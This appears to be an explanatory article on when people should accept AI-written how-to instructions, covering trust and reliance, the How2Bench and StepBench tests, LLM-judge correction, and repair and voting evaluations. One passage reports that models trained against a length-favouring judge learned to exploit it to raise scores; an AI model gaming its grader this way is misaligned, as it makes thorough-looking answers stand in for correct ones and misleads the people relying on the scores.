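# When to accept step-by-step instructions from AI systems

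## What is procedural advice from an AI, and what does it mean to accept it?

Procedural advice is instruction in how to carry out a task, which the person advised then performs. Examples include recipes, repair manuals and a tax office's guide to filing a return. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, people have also been able to get such advice from chatbots, which are programs that reply to questions in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. A driver with a flat tyre can describe the car to a chatbot and get a numbered list of steps. Whether the driver should follow them depends partly on how often such lists are right and partly on what happens when one is wrong.

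The list is a procedure, an ordered set of actions meant to reach a stated goal. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) defines the word in nearly the same way, as a "goal-conditioned sequence of actions". The project collects how-to texts from the web and uses them to grade AI-written ones. It also separates procedures that a model only describes from procedures that a computer can execute. A model's instructions for replacing a kitchen tap are only a description. Neither the model nor any other program can carry them out to see whether they work, so the first full test usually comes when a person follows them.

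### How a procedure differs from other answers

Much of what people ask a chatbot for is plain fact. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, uses running to illustrate how facts differ from advice. The qualifying times for the Boston Marathon are the same for everyone of a given age and gender, while a workout plan has to fit the runner who asked for it. Some procedures don't depend on the person, however. The right way to change a wheel on a given car is the same for every owner. The more important difference is that a procedure can fail even if every sentence in it is true, because a step is missing or out of order.

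Procedural advice also takes the goal as settled. Whether to repair an old car or sell it is a question about goals, and sensible people may answer it differently. Once the goal is to get the spare wheel on, there is a fairly clear test of success. The distinction is not completely strict, because if someone asks how to patch a tyre that is beyond repair, a good adviser would question the goal.

Procedural advice also differs from the use of an AI agent, which carries out the task itself, for instance by operating a web browser or by writing and running code. An agent's user inspects the result, whereas the user of procedural advice performs each step, can stop and check between steps, and is exposed to any physical danger, such as a falling car. Chatterji and colleagues sort messages into "asking" (49% of the total), "doing" (40%) and "expressing" (11%), but these labels do not separate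 advice from agents. "Doing" covers any request for a finished output, so it includes a request for a printable training plan for an injured runner, even though the runner does the exercises.

Changing a tyre shows why the order of steps matters. The driver parks on firm, level ground, sets the handbrake and slightly loosens the wheel nuts while the wheel is still on the road. The driver then places the jack under the jacking point, raises the car, removes the nuts, fits the spare, tightens the nuts lightly, lowers the car, and only then tightens them fully. Loosening the nuts is harmless before the car is raised, but afterwards the wheel spins and a hard pull on the wrench can rock the car off the jack.

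Steps also have parameters, such as times, quantities and places. The jack has to sit at a particular point under the sill, the nuts need a particular torque (turning force), and a compact spare usually needs a much higher pressure than an ordinary tyre. "Tighten the nuts firmly" is correct but leaves out the torque value. Stopping halfway can also make things worse. A car on a jack with one wheel off is in a worse state than a car with a flat tyre, which can wait for help.

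Chang and colleagues found both kinds of fault in AI-written procedures. One procedure, for selling a share of a jointly owned apartment, had five steps that covered the notary, the letter to the co-owners and the signing, but left out the 30 days that the seller must give the co-owners to say whether they want to buy. In another, for glazed nuts in a slow cooker, the model's instruction was to cook on low heat until the glaze thickens. The original recipe calls for 15 minutes on high with the lid on, then two to three hours on low with the lid off. Chang and colleagues class both faults as critical failures, meaning they are serious enough to keep the user from reaching the goal.

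An AI that gets nearly every step right can still give many procedures that contain an error, especially long ones. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, a five-step procedure has about a 90% chance of being entirely right, and a fifteen-step one about 74%. Real errors cluster, and many do no harm, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates of any chatbot's accuracy.

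A chatbot usually writes a new list of steps for each request. Chatterji and colleagues explain that developers first train the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train it further to produce responses judged to be good, using example answers, automated graders or questions with known solutions. The model builds its reply piece by piece from the probabilities of possible next words. ChatGPT can also search the web, and its reply may then draw on a page that the user could open too. But a chatbot has no information about the user's situation, such as which car it is, how steep the road is or whether the spare has air in it, unless the user types it in or sends a picture.

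### How much how-to advice people seek

Chatterji and colleagues estimated that 8.5% of messages to ChatGPT were requests for how-to advice, based on a sample of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. By the end of that period users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day, so 8.5% is more than 200 million requests a day. This probably undercounts procedural advice, because they classified recipes as information-seeking, programming as technical help, and health, fitness and self-care separately. A question about treating a burn or glazing nuts may well fall outside the 8.5%.

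Newer data exist for the wider category of practical guidance, which includes how-to advice but also tutoring, creative ideas and health questions. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) draws on messages from personal accounts up to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, found from the underlying files that practical guidance made up 28.1% of requests in September 2026 and had been the largest category every month since March 2025. In the 2025 study, how-to advice was 30% of practical guidance. If that proportion has held, how-to advice still accounts for between 8% and 9% of requests, from a user base that OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts at more than 1 billion people.

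Public surveys give a rougher picture. The Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). In a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, 4.5% of respondents, equivalent to about 12 million people, reported using AI instead of hiring a human, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026). Some of them presumably wanted AI to produce something, such as a logo or a letter, while others wanted instructions for a job such as fixing a dripping tap.

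### Trust, reliance and acceptance

USAFacts also reports that 35% of American households use AI to find information and that 14% of people trust that information. The percentages have different bases, so we can't subtract one from the other, but they suggest that many people use AI answers they would not say they trust.

In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of how people work with autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help one reach one's goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely, and the intention becomes reliance only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller but leave it off because there is no time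 to engage it. Conversely, a driver stranded at night without a handbook may follow a chatbot's instructions while doubting them.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed a rival definition in 1995, which Lee and See acknowledge as the most widely used. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper that offers a simple model of trust in AI, connects attitude and intention. In its model, people weigh their attitude against the risk they perceive, and the result is their intention to depend on the system. A working definition for step-by-step instructions can borrow from both definitions by treating trust as an attitude of willingness to depend on an adviser when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is acting on the advice, whatever one's attitude to the adviser. Researchers therefore can't infer what people do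 with a chatbot's instructions from a survey about trust, or infer trust from a record of what people did.

"Acceptance" describes what a user decides better than "reliance" or "belief" does. Reliance is the act itself, and attitudes such as belief are hard to adopt on purpose. Nobody can come to believe by an effort of will that 110 newton-metres is the right torque for a wheel nut. L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) contrasts a passive feeling of belief with an active policy of acceptance. Frankish's *The premising machine* (2004) quotes Cohen's definition, on which to accept that p is to have or adopt "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p". One counts p among the premises from which one works out what to do or think in a given context. Frankish takes this to be a commitment to a policy of action. Cohen's definition suits instructions because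 it covers rules as well as propositions, and "loosen the nuts first" is a rule, which is strictly speaking neither true nor false.

Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should express what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. A juror who feels sure of the defendant's guilt because of a newspaper story can still accept only what the court heard when reaching a verdict. Conversely, a chatbot user can accept and follow instructions without being convinced they are right.

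In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) reached a related distinction by considering how people plan. In his account, people guide their actions by partial plans and have to fill in the missing parts over time. "Get home tonight" is one such plan, and a flat tyre opens a gap in it that a list of steps can fill. Practical pressure can make it reasonable for a person to accept something in one context that they would reasonably not accept in another. The driver may accept the chatbot's torque figure for a slow two-mile trip to a garage but refuse it for a motorway journey with children in the back, without changing their mind about whether the figure is correct.

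Bratman also distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and pretence. Someone who reads the list to see how hard the job looks is only supposing. If they decide to do the job that way, they have accepted the instructions, and when they loosen the first nut, they are relying on them. Accepting instructions means taking them as the basis for action in a given situation, whether or not one believes they are correct. Acceptance can be partial, as when a driver takes the order of the steps from the chatbot and the torque from the handbook. It is harder to study than reliance because an experimenter can watch someone follow a step but has to infer the decision behind it.

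Reliability is how often an adviser's instructions are correct for a given kind of task. The kind of task matters because the same chatbot may give good instructions for changing a tyre and poor ones for filling in a tax form. Trustworthiness is whatever makes an adviser deserve trust. Philosophers dispute whether it goes beyond reliability, and whether trusting a machine makes sense at all. Calibration is the match between confidence, stated or felt, and accuracy. Lee and See use the word for the match between a person's trust and a machine's capabilities. They call too much trust "overtrust" and too little "distrust". They add that trust can be more or less specific. A user whose trust is highly specific will follow a chatbot's instructions on wheel nuts without checking them, but will check its instructions on brake lines.

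### Right and wrong advice, followed and not followed

Reliance on instructions is appropriate when a user follows correct ones or does not follow wrong ones. Following wrong instructions is overreliance, and not following correct ones is underreliance.

| | The instructions are right | The instructions are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user follows them** | Appropriate reliance: the spare goes on and stays on | Overreliance: the driver raises the car before loosening the nuts, and it slips off the jack |
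| **The user does not follow them** | Underreliance: the driver pays for a tow truck without needing one | Appropriate reliance: the driver checks the handbook and loosens the nuts first |

All four cells describe behaviour. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that overreliance is a behaviour. They distinguish it from trust and regard it as typically unintentional. These errors predate chatbots. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who put the benefits of automated controllers at risk by rejecting them.

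The table simplifies real use in at least two ways. First, a procedure can be right up to step six and wrong at step seven, so a careful user may belong in different cells at different steps. Second, the table leaves out blame. Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance both as adopting a wrong output and as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, and a user can do one without the other. A driver who follows a chatbot with an excellent record on wheel changes, and gets its one bad list, has overrelied in the first sense but arguably not in the second. The table uses the first sense, so it works well for counting outcomes afterwards but poorly for judging whether the driver was careless.

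The driver also can't tell at the time whether the instructions are right. Suppose that 90 of a chatbot's 100 procedures are right. Someone who follows all of them has 90 cases of appropriate reliance and 10 of overreliance, while someone who follows none has 10 of appropriate reliance and 90 of underreliance. To get more than 90 cases right, a user needs some way of telling good procedures from bad ones. This count also treats all mistakes as equal. When the task is jacking up a car, following none may be better, because 90 unnecessary tow trucks may be a better result than ten cars slipping off their jacks. For recipes, where the worst outcome is a spoiled dinner, following all of them is probably better.

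## How often are AI-written instructions free of critical errors?

The chatbot with 90 good procedures in 100 is an invented example. To find the real figure, someone would have to follow many of a chatbot's instructions and record what happened, which is impractical for most tasks. As Chang and colleagues point out, it could mean getting divorced or rewiring a house just to test a list of steps. Since researchers can't simply run instructions the way programmers run AI-written code, they compare the model's steps with a procedure from a website, called the reference, and look for differences that would matter.

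Counting how many words a procedure shares with a correct version is a poor way to grade it. Two good recipes for the same stew may have few phrases in common, while a tyre-changing procedure that raises the car before loosening the nuts uses almost the same words as the correct one. A grader has to read both versions. Chang and colleagues spent about $3,600 to have three people grade 200 procedures, whereas GPT-5, an OpenAI model, can grade 7,000 for about $15. Large tests therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of other models.

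### How2Bench

Chang and colleagues built the How2Bench test from their collection of web how-to texts. It has 7,000 procedures, 500 in each of 14 topics such as food, law, electronics and transport. Each procedure has a goal, a list of the tools and materials needed, and five to fifteen reference steps. The model receives the goal, the list and the number of steps, and must write exactly that many steps, each a single sentence with one main action.

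How2Judge, a small model that Chang and colleagues trained to imitate GPT-5's grading, then compares the new procedure with the reference and lists any critical failures. One is enough to fail the procedure. The score is the valid-plan rate:

valid-plan rate = procedures with no critical failure ÷ all procedures graded

Each procedure scores one if it has no critical errors and zero otherwise. A missing cooking time that ruins the dish gets the same zero as complete nonsense, while a clumsy but harmless step doesn't lower the score.

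GPT-5 scored 68.0%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 64.3% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.1%. Taken at face value, GPT-5's score means that about a third of its procedures had a critical failure. These models are from 2025, and the best models now available would probably do better.

That third includes some refusals. GPT-5 declined to give steps for a laboratory method of copying a ring of DNA, and How2Judge counted this as a failure, although a refusal can't mislead anyone. Chang and colleagues saw refusals only occasionally, so they probably don't affect the result much. The equal weighting of topics may matter more. How2Bench counts a religious ritual or an industrial process as much as a recipe, so 68% is not the chance that a typical user's question gets a sound answer.

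### StepBench

A newer test produced much higher scores. In *STEPBENCH*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and gave models only the goal of each, such as making cake flour from all-purpose flour. They used the same idea of a critical failure and trained their own small judge, StepEval, on GPT-5's grades. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, wrote valid plans for 92.1% of the goals, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Flash at 84.5%.

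Rahmani and colleagues also set narrower tasks that need no judge because the answers are known in advance. In one, they shuffled the steps of each reference procedure and asked the model to put them back in order. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but it restored the exact order for only 63.0% of procedures. Its success rate was 86.8% for procedures with two steps and 33.1% for those with nine or more.

The 63.0% is well below 92.1%, but it comes from strict scoring. Only the reference order counts as right, even when steps such as grating cheese and chopping an onion could come in either order. On a measure that gives credit for nearly correct orders, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 76.6 out of 100 on the longest procedures. The 63.0% therefore doesn't imply a 37% rate of harmful mistakes. The two-step procedures are the easiest to interpret, because a wrong answer can only be a reversal or an unreadable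 reply. GPT-5.6 Sol missed about 13% of them. Some of those reversals must be harmless, but Rahmani and colleagues did not separate them from harmful ones, such as raising the car before loosening the nuts.

Another task is closer to something a user might try. Rahmani and colleagues replaced one step of a correct procedure with a step from a different procedure in the same category, then asked models which step was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly 66.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 71.1%. The task is harder in practice, because a user who asks a chatbot to check a list doesn't know whether it contains a mistake. These errors were also artificial, and real ones may be easier or harder to find. Even so, a chatbot's approval of a list is weak evidence that the list is correct.

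WikiHow articles are widely available online, so models may have seen the reference procedures during training. To check for this, Rahmani and colleagues collected 214 procedures from articles that first appeared in 2026. They matched the old and new sets for category and length. The valid-plan rate was an average of 16.2 percentage points lower on the new procedures across 14 model configurations, and 15.7 points lower for GPT-5.6 Sol.

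Memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole fall. The models spotted wrong or missing steps about as well in the new procedures as in the old ones, which would be odd if they had simply memorised the old ones. Chang and colleagues tested memorisation more directly by training two models on the same source pages up to ten times. The valid-plan rate on procedures from those pages rose by at most 3.3 points for the smaller model and 6.1 for the larger.

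The new set also differs from the old one in the length of its goals, which average 7.1 words compared with 10.6 in the old one. A shorter goal leaves a model more room to choose a sensible method that isn't the one in the reference. The new set is also small, and Rahmani and colleagues could not establish when GPT-5.6 Sol's training ended. The fall doesn't prove memorisation, and they don't treat it as proof. But someone asking about a new or recently changed task shouldn't count on 92%.

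### What a passing grade means

StepBench instructs its judge to rely on outside knowledge as little as possible, and describes the reference procedure, taken from a web page, as guaranteed to achieve the goal. This makes grading more consistent, but a procedure that agrees with the page on the essentials passes even if the page is wrong. A model that corrects the page's mistake can fail.

The judge's own instructions contain a good example. They include a reference recipe for red lentil dhal that soaks the lentils for eight hours and then steams them in an oven. The other recipe soaks them for 30 minutes and simmers them on the stove. The instructions class the shorter soak as a critical failure. Plenty of cooks don't soak red lentils at all, and the second recipe would very likely produce dinner. (The goal did ask for an oven, so there is a better case for failing it on that ground.)

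In a check by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rated 96.6% of the How2Bench references as valid. This is only partly reassuring, because GPT-4.1 had also extracted the references. The wikiHow articles behind StepBench have better credentials, since a subject expert co-wrote 96.1% of them, but wikiHow staff had physically tried out the instructions in only 59 of the 2,920 articles.

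Rahmani and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 to remove unnecessary steps from the wikiHow procedures and fix their order. Three people checked 200 of the results, and a majority judged 81.5% of them correct, so a fair number of the references may lack a step or have one in the wrong place. Nobody in either project carried out the AI-written procedures. Chang and colleagues therefore call their score a proxy and say it is no substitute for expert review where safety is at stake.

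### Why 68% and 92% cannot be compared

The tests behind GPT-5's 68.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.1% differ too much to show that the error rate fell by three quarters from one model to the other.

| | How2Bench | StepBench |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the references | Tutorials from many websites | wikiHow |
| Steps per reference | 5 to 15 | Median of 4, range 1 to 28 |
| What the model receives | Goal, resources and number of steps | Goal only |
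| Form of the answer | Exact number of one-sentence steps | Ordered steps, number left open |
| Judge | How2Judge | StepEval |
| Best valid-plan rate | 68.0% (GPT-5) | 92.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Qwen3 32B, without extended reasoning on StepBench | 46.0% | 73.8% |

The 24-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could come entirely from differences between the tests. Qwen3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was run on both tests and scored almost 28 points higher on StepBench (last row). GPT-5.6 Sol may well be the better model, but showing that would require running both models on the same procedures with the same judge.

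The How2Bench format probably lowers scores in one respect and raises them in another. A single sentence leaves little room for temperatures, torques and warnings that a chatbot would normally include. But the number of steps and the list of tools are hints. Telling a model to write seven steps and use a receipt, for example, gives it information about the procedure that an ordinary user, who doesn't know the procedure, couldn't supply.

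### How much the judge's mistakes matter

Both judges make many mistakes when measured against people's verdicts. Chang and colleagues compared How2Judge with the majority view of three people on 200 procedures. How2Judge passed 81.4% of the procedures that the people considered valid and failed 79.6% of those in which they found a critical failure, so it was wrong about roughly one in five of each.

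The two kinds of mistake cancel out only at one particular score. Suppose that 78 of a model's 100 procedures are valid. How2Judge passes 81.4% of those 78, or about 63.5. It also wrongly passes 20.4% of the 22 bad ones, or about 4.5. The model scores 68%, ten points below its true rate. Mistakes about good procedures outweigh mistakes about bad ones because there are more good procedures.

The calculation also works backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula:

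corrected rate = (score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of valid procedures the judge passes, and specificity is the share of faulty ones it fails. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction and traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. For GPT-5, the formula gives (0.680 + 0.796 − 1) ÷ (0.814 + 0.796 − 1), or about 78%.

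This correction would cut GPT-5's share of faulty procedures from about a third to less than a quarter. It would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of procedures free of critical errors only slightly, to about 59%, so the gap between the two models would grow from 12 percentage points to nearly 20.

The first of two problems with the corrected figure is the small sample. The published percentages imply that the 200 procedures included 102 valid ones and 98 faulty ones. By the usual formula, the corrected 78% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the uncorrected 68% is just about within range.

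Applying the correction to StepBench reveals the more serious problem. Rahmani and colleagues found that StepEval passed 84.8% of valid plans and failed 80.2% of faulty ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 92.1%, the formula gives 0.723 ÷ 0.650, or 111%, which is impossible because the share of valid plans cannot exceed 100%.

If StepEval passed only 84.8% of valid plans, a model that never made a mistake would score 84.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1%, so StepEval must pass at least 92.1% of this model's valid plans, assuming it passes valid plans more often than invalid ones. Chance in which 200 plans were sampled may explain part of the difference. But about half of those plans contained a critical failure, so they were much worse overall than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A strong model's valid plans may also be more clearly valid, with fewer oddities for a judge to misread.

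A judge's agreement with people on one set of plans therefore doesn't carry over to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the general point that corrected scores can be badly biased when researchers apply the same agreement rates to models on which the judge behaves differently. The bias grows as the judge gets worse.

The same doubt applies to the 78%. If How2Judge passes 92% of GPT-5's valid procedures rather than 81.4%, the corrected rate drops from 78% to about 66%, slightly below the raw score. We can't reliably choose between these figures without human grades for GPT-5's own procedures. A reasonable estimate is that human graders would have found a critical failure in a fifth to a third of GPT-5's How2Bench procedures.

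Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. On the How2Bench sample, each annotator agreed with the other two between 84.7% and 88.5% of the time, and in early trials many annotators missed obvious errors in fluent text. The sample also left out procedures that need specialist knowledge, which are presumably harder to grade.

Similarly vague steps can get different verdicts. In one such procedure, a DNA-copying task, the machine has to run through a set programme of temperatures and times. Claude Opus 4.5's step called for "appropriate cycling conditions", and How2Judge passed the procedure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's step called for a programme "optimized for whole plasmid amplification and nick repair", and How2Judge failed the procedure as too vague. Neither model gave any temperatures, so a technician who didn't already know the programme could not have followed either version.

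Scores can vary widely depending on the judge. For Qwen3 8B, a small open model, How2Judge gave a valid-plan rate of 38.5%, GPT-5 gave 32.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 20.1%. Rankings are much more stable. When Chang and colleagues had models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families grade one another's procedures, the models ranked in the same order under every judge. This eases the worry that How2Judge favours GPT-5 because it was trained on GPT-5's grades. How2Bench is therefore decent for comparing two models' procedures but poor for estimating exactly how often either model gets one right.

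Judges also tend to favour longer answers. Chang and colleagues found that rewriting a procedure in more words could raise its score even when they tried to add no new information. Models trained against the judge learned to exploit this until the training also controlled length. For GPT-5, an increase in length equal to 10% of the reference went with about 15% higher odds of passing. Some of the extra words may be useful details, but a long, thorough-looking answer is not a reliable sign that the steps are correct.

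### Longer procedures fail more often

Small error rates per step add up over a long procedure. If a procedure has ten independent steps, the chance that all of them are right is about 90% when each step is 99% reliable, and about 60% when each is 95% reliable.

Such calculations don't account for the clustering of real errors. Chang and colleagues measured the effect of the number of steps directly, using a statistical model that held constant the topic, the number of tools and materials, and the relative length of the text. The number of steps in the reference procedure predicted failure better than any other factor they examined. For GPT-5, each extra step reduced the odds of a valid procedure by 15.4%.

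Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Each additional step multiplies the odds by 0.846, so five more steps would lower them to about 1.73 to 1, a 63% chance. Adding ten steps instead of five would lower the chance to about 43%. The other leading models did worse. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the multiplier was 0.795, so five more steps would lower an 80% chance to about 56%.

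GPT-5's fall from 80% to 63% is consistent with independent errors and a reliability of a little over 95% for each added step. Multiplying the steps' reliabilities is therefore a fair guide to how fast the risk grows, even though errors are not independent.

These results don't show that asking for fewer steps makes a procedure safer. In How2Bench, the number of steps comes from the reference, so it partly measures how complicated the task is. Condensing a twelve-step brake repair into six sentences leaves the same things to get right and less room to explain them. Breaking the task into stages makes more sense if the user can check the result of each stage before going on, because an early mistake is then less likely to spoil later steps.

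The effect of length is also a reason to be careful with StepBench's 92.1%, because half of its procedures have four steps or fewer, while How2Bench has none that short. Replacing a phone screen or contesting a parking fine can easily take more than ten steps.

### The kinds of error

Chang and colleagues read through a small number of failed procedures, and Rahmani and colleagues give further examples. The critical failures include the following.

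- A necessary action is missing. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave a method for turning all-purpose flour into cake flour that consisted of sifting it several times. The reference replaces two tablespoons of the flour with cornstarch, and no amount of sifting will do that.
- A time, quantity or temperature is missing, so that the user can't carry out the step without finding the value elsewhere.
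- A value is wrong, such as the soaking time for a dried ingredient.
- An action is unsafe, or comes at a point where it can't work. One chemistry procedure put the drying agent into the flask before heating, when it belonged at the very end.
- Two steps contradict each other. A procedure for a wooden toy had the user cut five equal pieces and then arrange them from largest to smallest.
- The steps lead to a different goal. Asked how to blur the background in a Zoom video call, Llama 3.1 8B gave steps for replacing the background with a picture.

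Neither group counted how often each kind of error occurs, so we don't know which is most common. Some are much easier to notice than others. The toy-maker will realise that something is wrong on seeing five equal pieces of wood, but an omission may go unnoticed.

The clearest case is Gemini 2.5 Pro's procedure for selling an apartment, which left out the 30-day wait for the co-owners. It included a step for keeping the postal receipt for the letter to the co-owners, which makes it seem to protect their right even though it leaves out the wait. A seller who followed it would have no reason to stop between posting the letter and signing the sale, and might learn of the mistake only when a co-owner objected.

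Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both included the wait, and How2Judge passed both plans. But Claude Opus 4.5 called it "the statutory waiting period" and GPT-5 called it "the statutory response period", and neither gave its length, so a seller would still have to look it up. A plan that passes these tests can leave the user with work to do, and it is safest with users who know enough to recognize that work.

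### What the tests leave out

Before building How2Bench, Chang and colleagues removed procedures that depend on a particular organisation, website, product or brand, because the right answer changes over time and a judge can't assess it without knowing the details. They also removed procedures that involve clicking through software menus, since buttons move and get new names. Finally, they removed pure calculations, open-ended creative tasks and lists whose order doesn't matter.

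These choices are sensible for a test that has to stay valid for years, but they exclude much of what people ask. How to register to vote depends on the state's rules and deadlines, how to reset a router depends on the model, and how to turn off a phone's location tracking depends on the software version. A chatbot's answer to any of these can be out of date, which is less of a risk with a recipe. StepBench does include software tasks, and Android phones are its largest category, but the judge compares the answer with a wikiHow article that may itself describe outdated menus.

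Both tests also grade a single reply to a short, clear request. Real users leave out facts that matter, such as the age of the wiring, which makes errors more likely. But they can also report that a screw won't turn, or send a photograph, and the chatbot may then correct its mistake. Neither test's valid-plan rate shows which effect is larger. For repairs, voting, health and software, tests of those particular tasks are better evidence.

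## How does reliability differ between repairs, official procedures, health and software?

In tests from 2026, chatbots gave voters outdated deadlines, left safety warnings out of phone repairs and recommended software packages that don't exist. The tests used different questions and grading, so their scores can't be used to rank the fields by risk. The tests are more useful for learning which mistakes to expect in each field.

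### Repairs

Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, collected 991 questions from Reddit: 350 about recovering lost data, 335 about phones and 306 about computers. A technician with more than ten years' experience in the field wrote a reference answer to each question, drawing on the most popular Reddit replies. Second technicians checked the answers and revised only 31. These answers are probably more dependable than the web tutorials behind How2Bench and StepBench, although the technicians had only the written questions and couldn't examine the devices.

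Rahman and colleagues asked six models the questions in English and in a Bangla translation. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored each answer from one to five on each of correctness, completeness and practicality, and zero or one on safety. It had the technician's answer only when grading correctness.

GPT-5.4, also from OpenAI, did best overall, with a combined score of 0.84 out of 1 for data recovery in English. Rahman and colleagues calculate this score by dividing each of the three five-point grades by five and averaging the results with the safety grade. An unsafe answer with full marks on the other three grades therefore scores 0.75, higher than the 0.70 for a safe answer with three points out of five on each. Someone about to open a phone should clearly prefer the safe answer, so the separate grades matter more than the combined score.

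On the phone questions, GPT-5.4's English answers averaged about 3.3 points for correctness, where three points means an answer is partly accurate but misses important technical points. The same answers averaged about 4.4 for completeness, which the judge graded without seeing the technician's answer. The two grades measure different things, but the gap suggests that an answer can look thorough and still lack what a technician would have included.

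Several strong models got much worse safety grades for phone repair. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 all scored below 0.25 in both languages, so the judge considered more than three-quarters of their answers unsafe. Rahman and colleagues read Claude 4.6's unsafe answers and found that warnings were often missing or weak, for example about batteries, liquid damage or power faults. A missing warning can be serious because a phone battery can catch fire if someone punctures or bends it.

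Still, a score below 0.25 probably makes these models look more dangerous than they are in an ordinary chat. They were told to answer in one concise paragraph and to work with the information given, so they had little room for warnings and could not ask which phone it was. Chatbots usually write longer answers, although a user who asks for a quick one may get similar omissions.

The choice of judge is another weakness. GPT-5.4 mini belongs to the same family as the winning model, GPT-5.4, and Rahman and colleagues did not have people check its grades. On How2Bench, the models ranked the same whichever company's model did the grading, which is mildly reassuring. But judging safety is a different task, and GPT-5.4 mini did it without a reference answer. GPT-5.4 may well be the best of the six models, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

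The individual mistakes are more informative than the scores. In data recovery, GPT-5.4 sometimes recommended a disk-repair tool before copying the drive. Such a tool writes to the disk, which can destroy the data the owner wants back if the drive is failing or holds deleted files. As with the wheel nuts, the danger comes from the order of the steps. The safe order is to copy the drive first and then work on the copy.

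For phones, GPT-5.4 sometimes described hazardous battery work or a technician's repair without making clear where an amateur should stop. For computers, it tended to produce long checklists full of commands without saying which step was most likely to help. It did better with encrypted data, faulty connectors and cables, and repairs that begin with inspecting the part or taking a simple electrical measurement.

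Answers in Bangla were generally worse. GPT-5.4's average correctness score on phone questions fell from about 3.3 to 2.9, and weaker models' answers also became much less complete. Qwen 3.6 was an exception, as its results differed little overall between the languages. Safety grades weren't consistently lower in Bangla.

### Official procedures

Answers about voting are easier to grade than answers about phone repair because the rules are public and each has an official source. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026) tested the free versions of six models, with web search switched on, for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research organisation. They asked 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten US states, on topics such as registration, identification and voting by mail. Each model answered every question in English and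 Spanish, giving 900 answers in each language.

The researchers first wrote complete answers from official sources. A language model then flagged possible problems in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts graded the answers by hand. They marked an answer as incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still have a problem, such as a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. This grade is close to a critical failure, except that people made the final decision.

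In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong in some other way. GPT-5.5 got 89% right and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark all scored between 61% and 66%. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once, so the small differences among those four mean little.

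The average would probably be higher for the whole country, because De la Fuente and colleagues chose some of the states for rules that had recently changed or were the subject of lawsuits, and a model is most likely to be out of date on such rules. Three of the questions with the most outdated or wrong answers show how much the consequences can vary.

| State | Outdated answer | Rule for 2026 | Possible effect on a voter |
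|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Voters have five business days after Election Day to resolve a signature mismatch | They have five calendar days | Misses the deadline and loses the vote |
| Pennsylvania | A missing or wrong date on the outer envelope is enough to reject a mail ballot | A date mistake alone can't disqualify a valid ballot | Wrongly assumes that the vote is lost |
| Minnesota | The witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any US citizen aged 18 or over can be the witness | Spends time looking for a particular kind of witness |

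The Arizona mistake is the worst of these. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline of five business days after the election, which in November 2026 was Tuesday the 10th. The correct deadline was five calendar days after the election, Sunday the 8th, so a voter who planned to deal with the problem on Monday would have been too late. Some answers to other questions falsely suggested that anyone could return another voter's ballot, which is a crime in certain circumstances in some states. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong election date.

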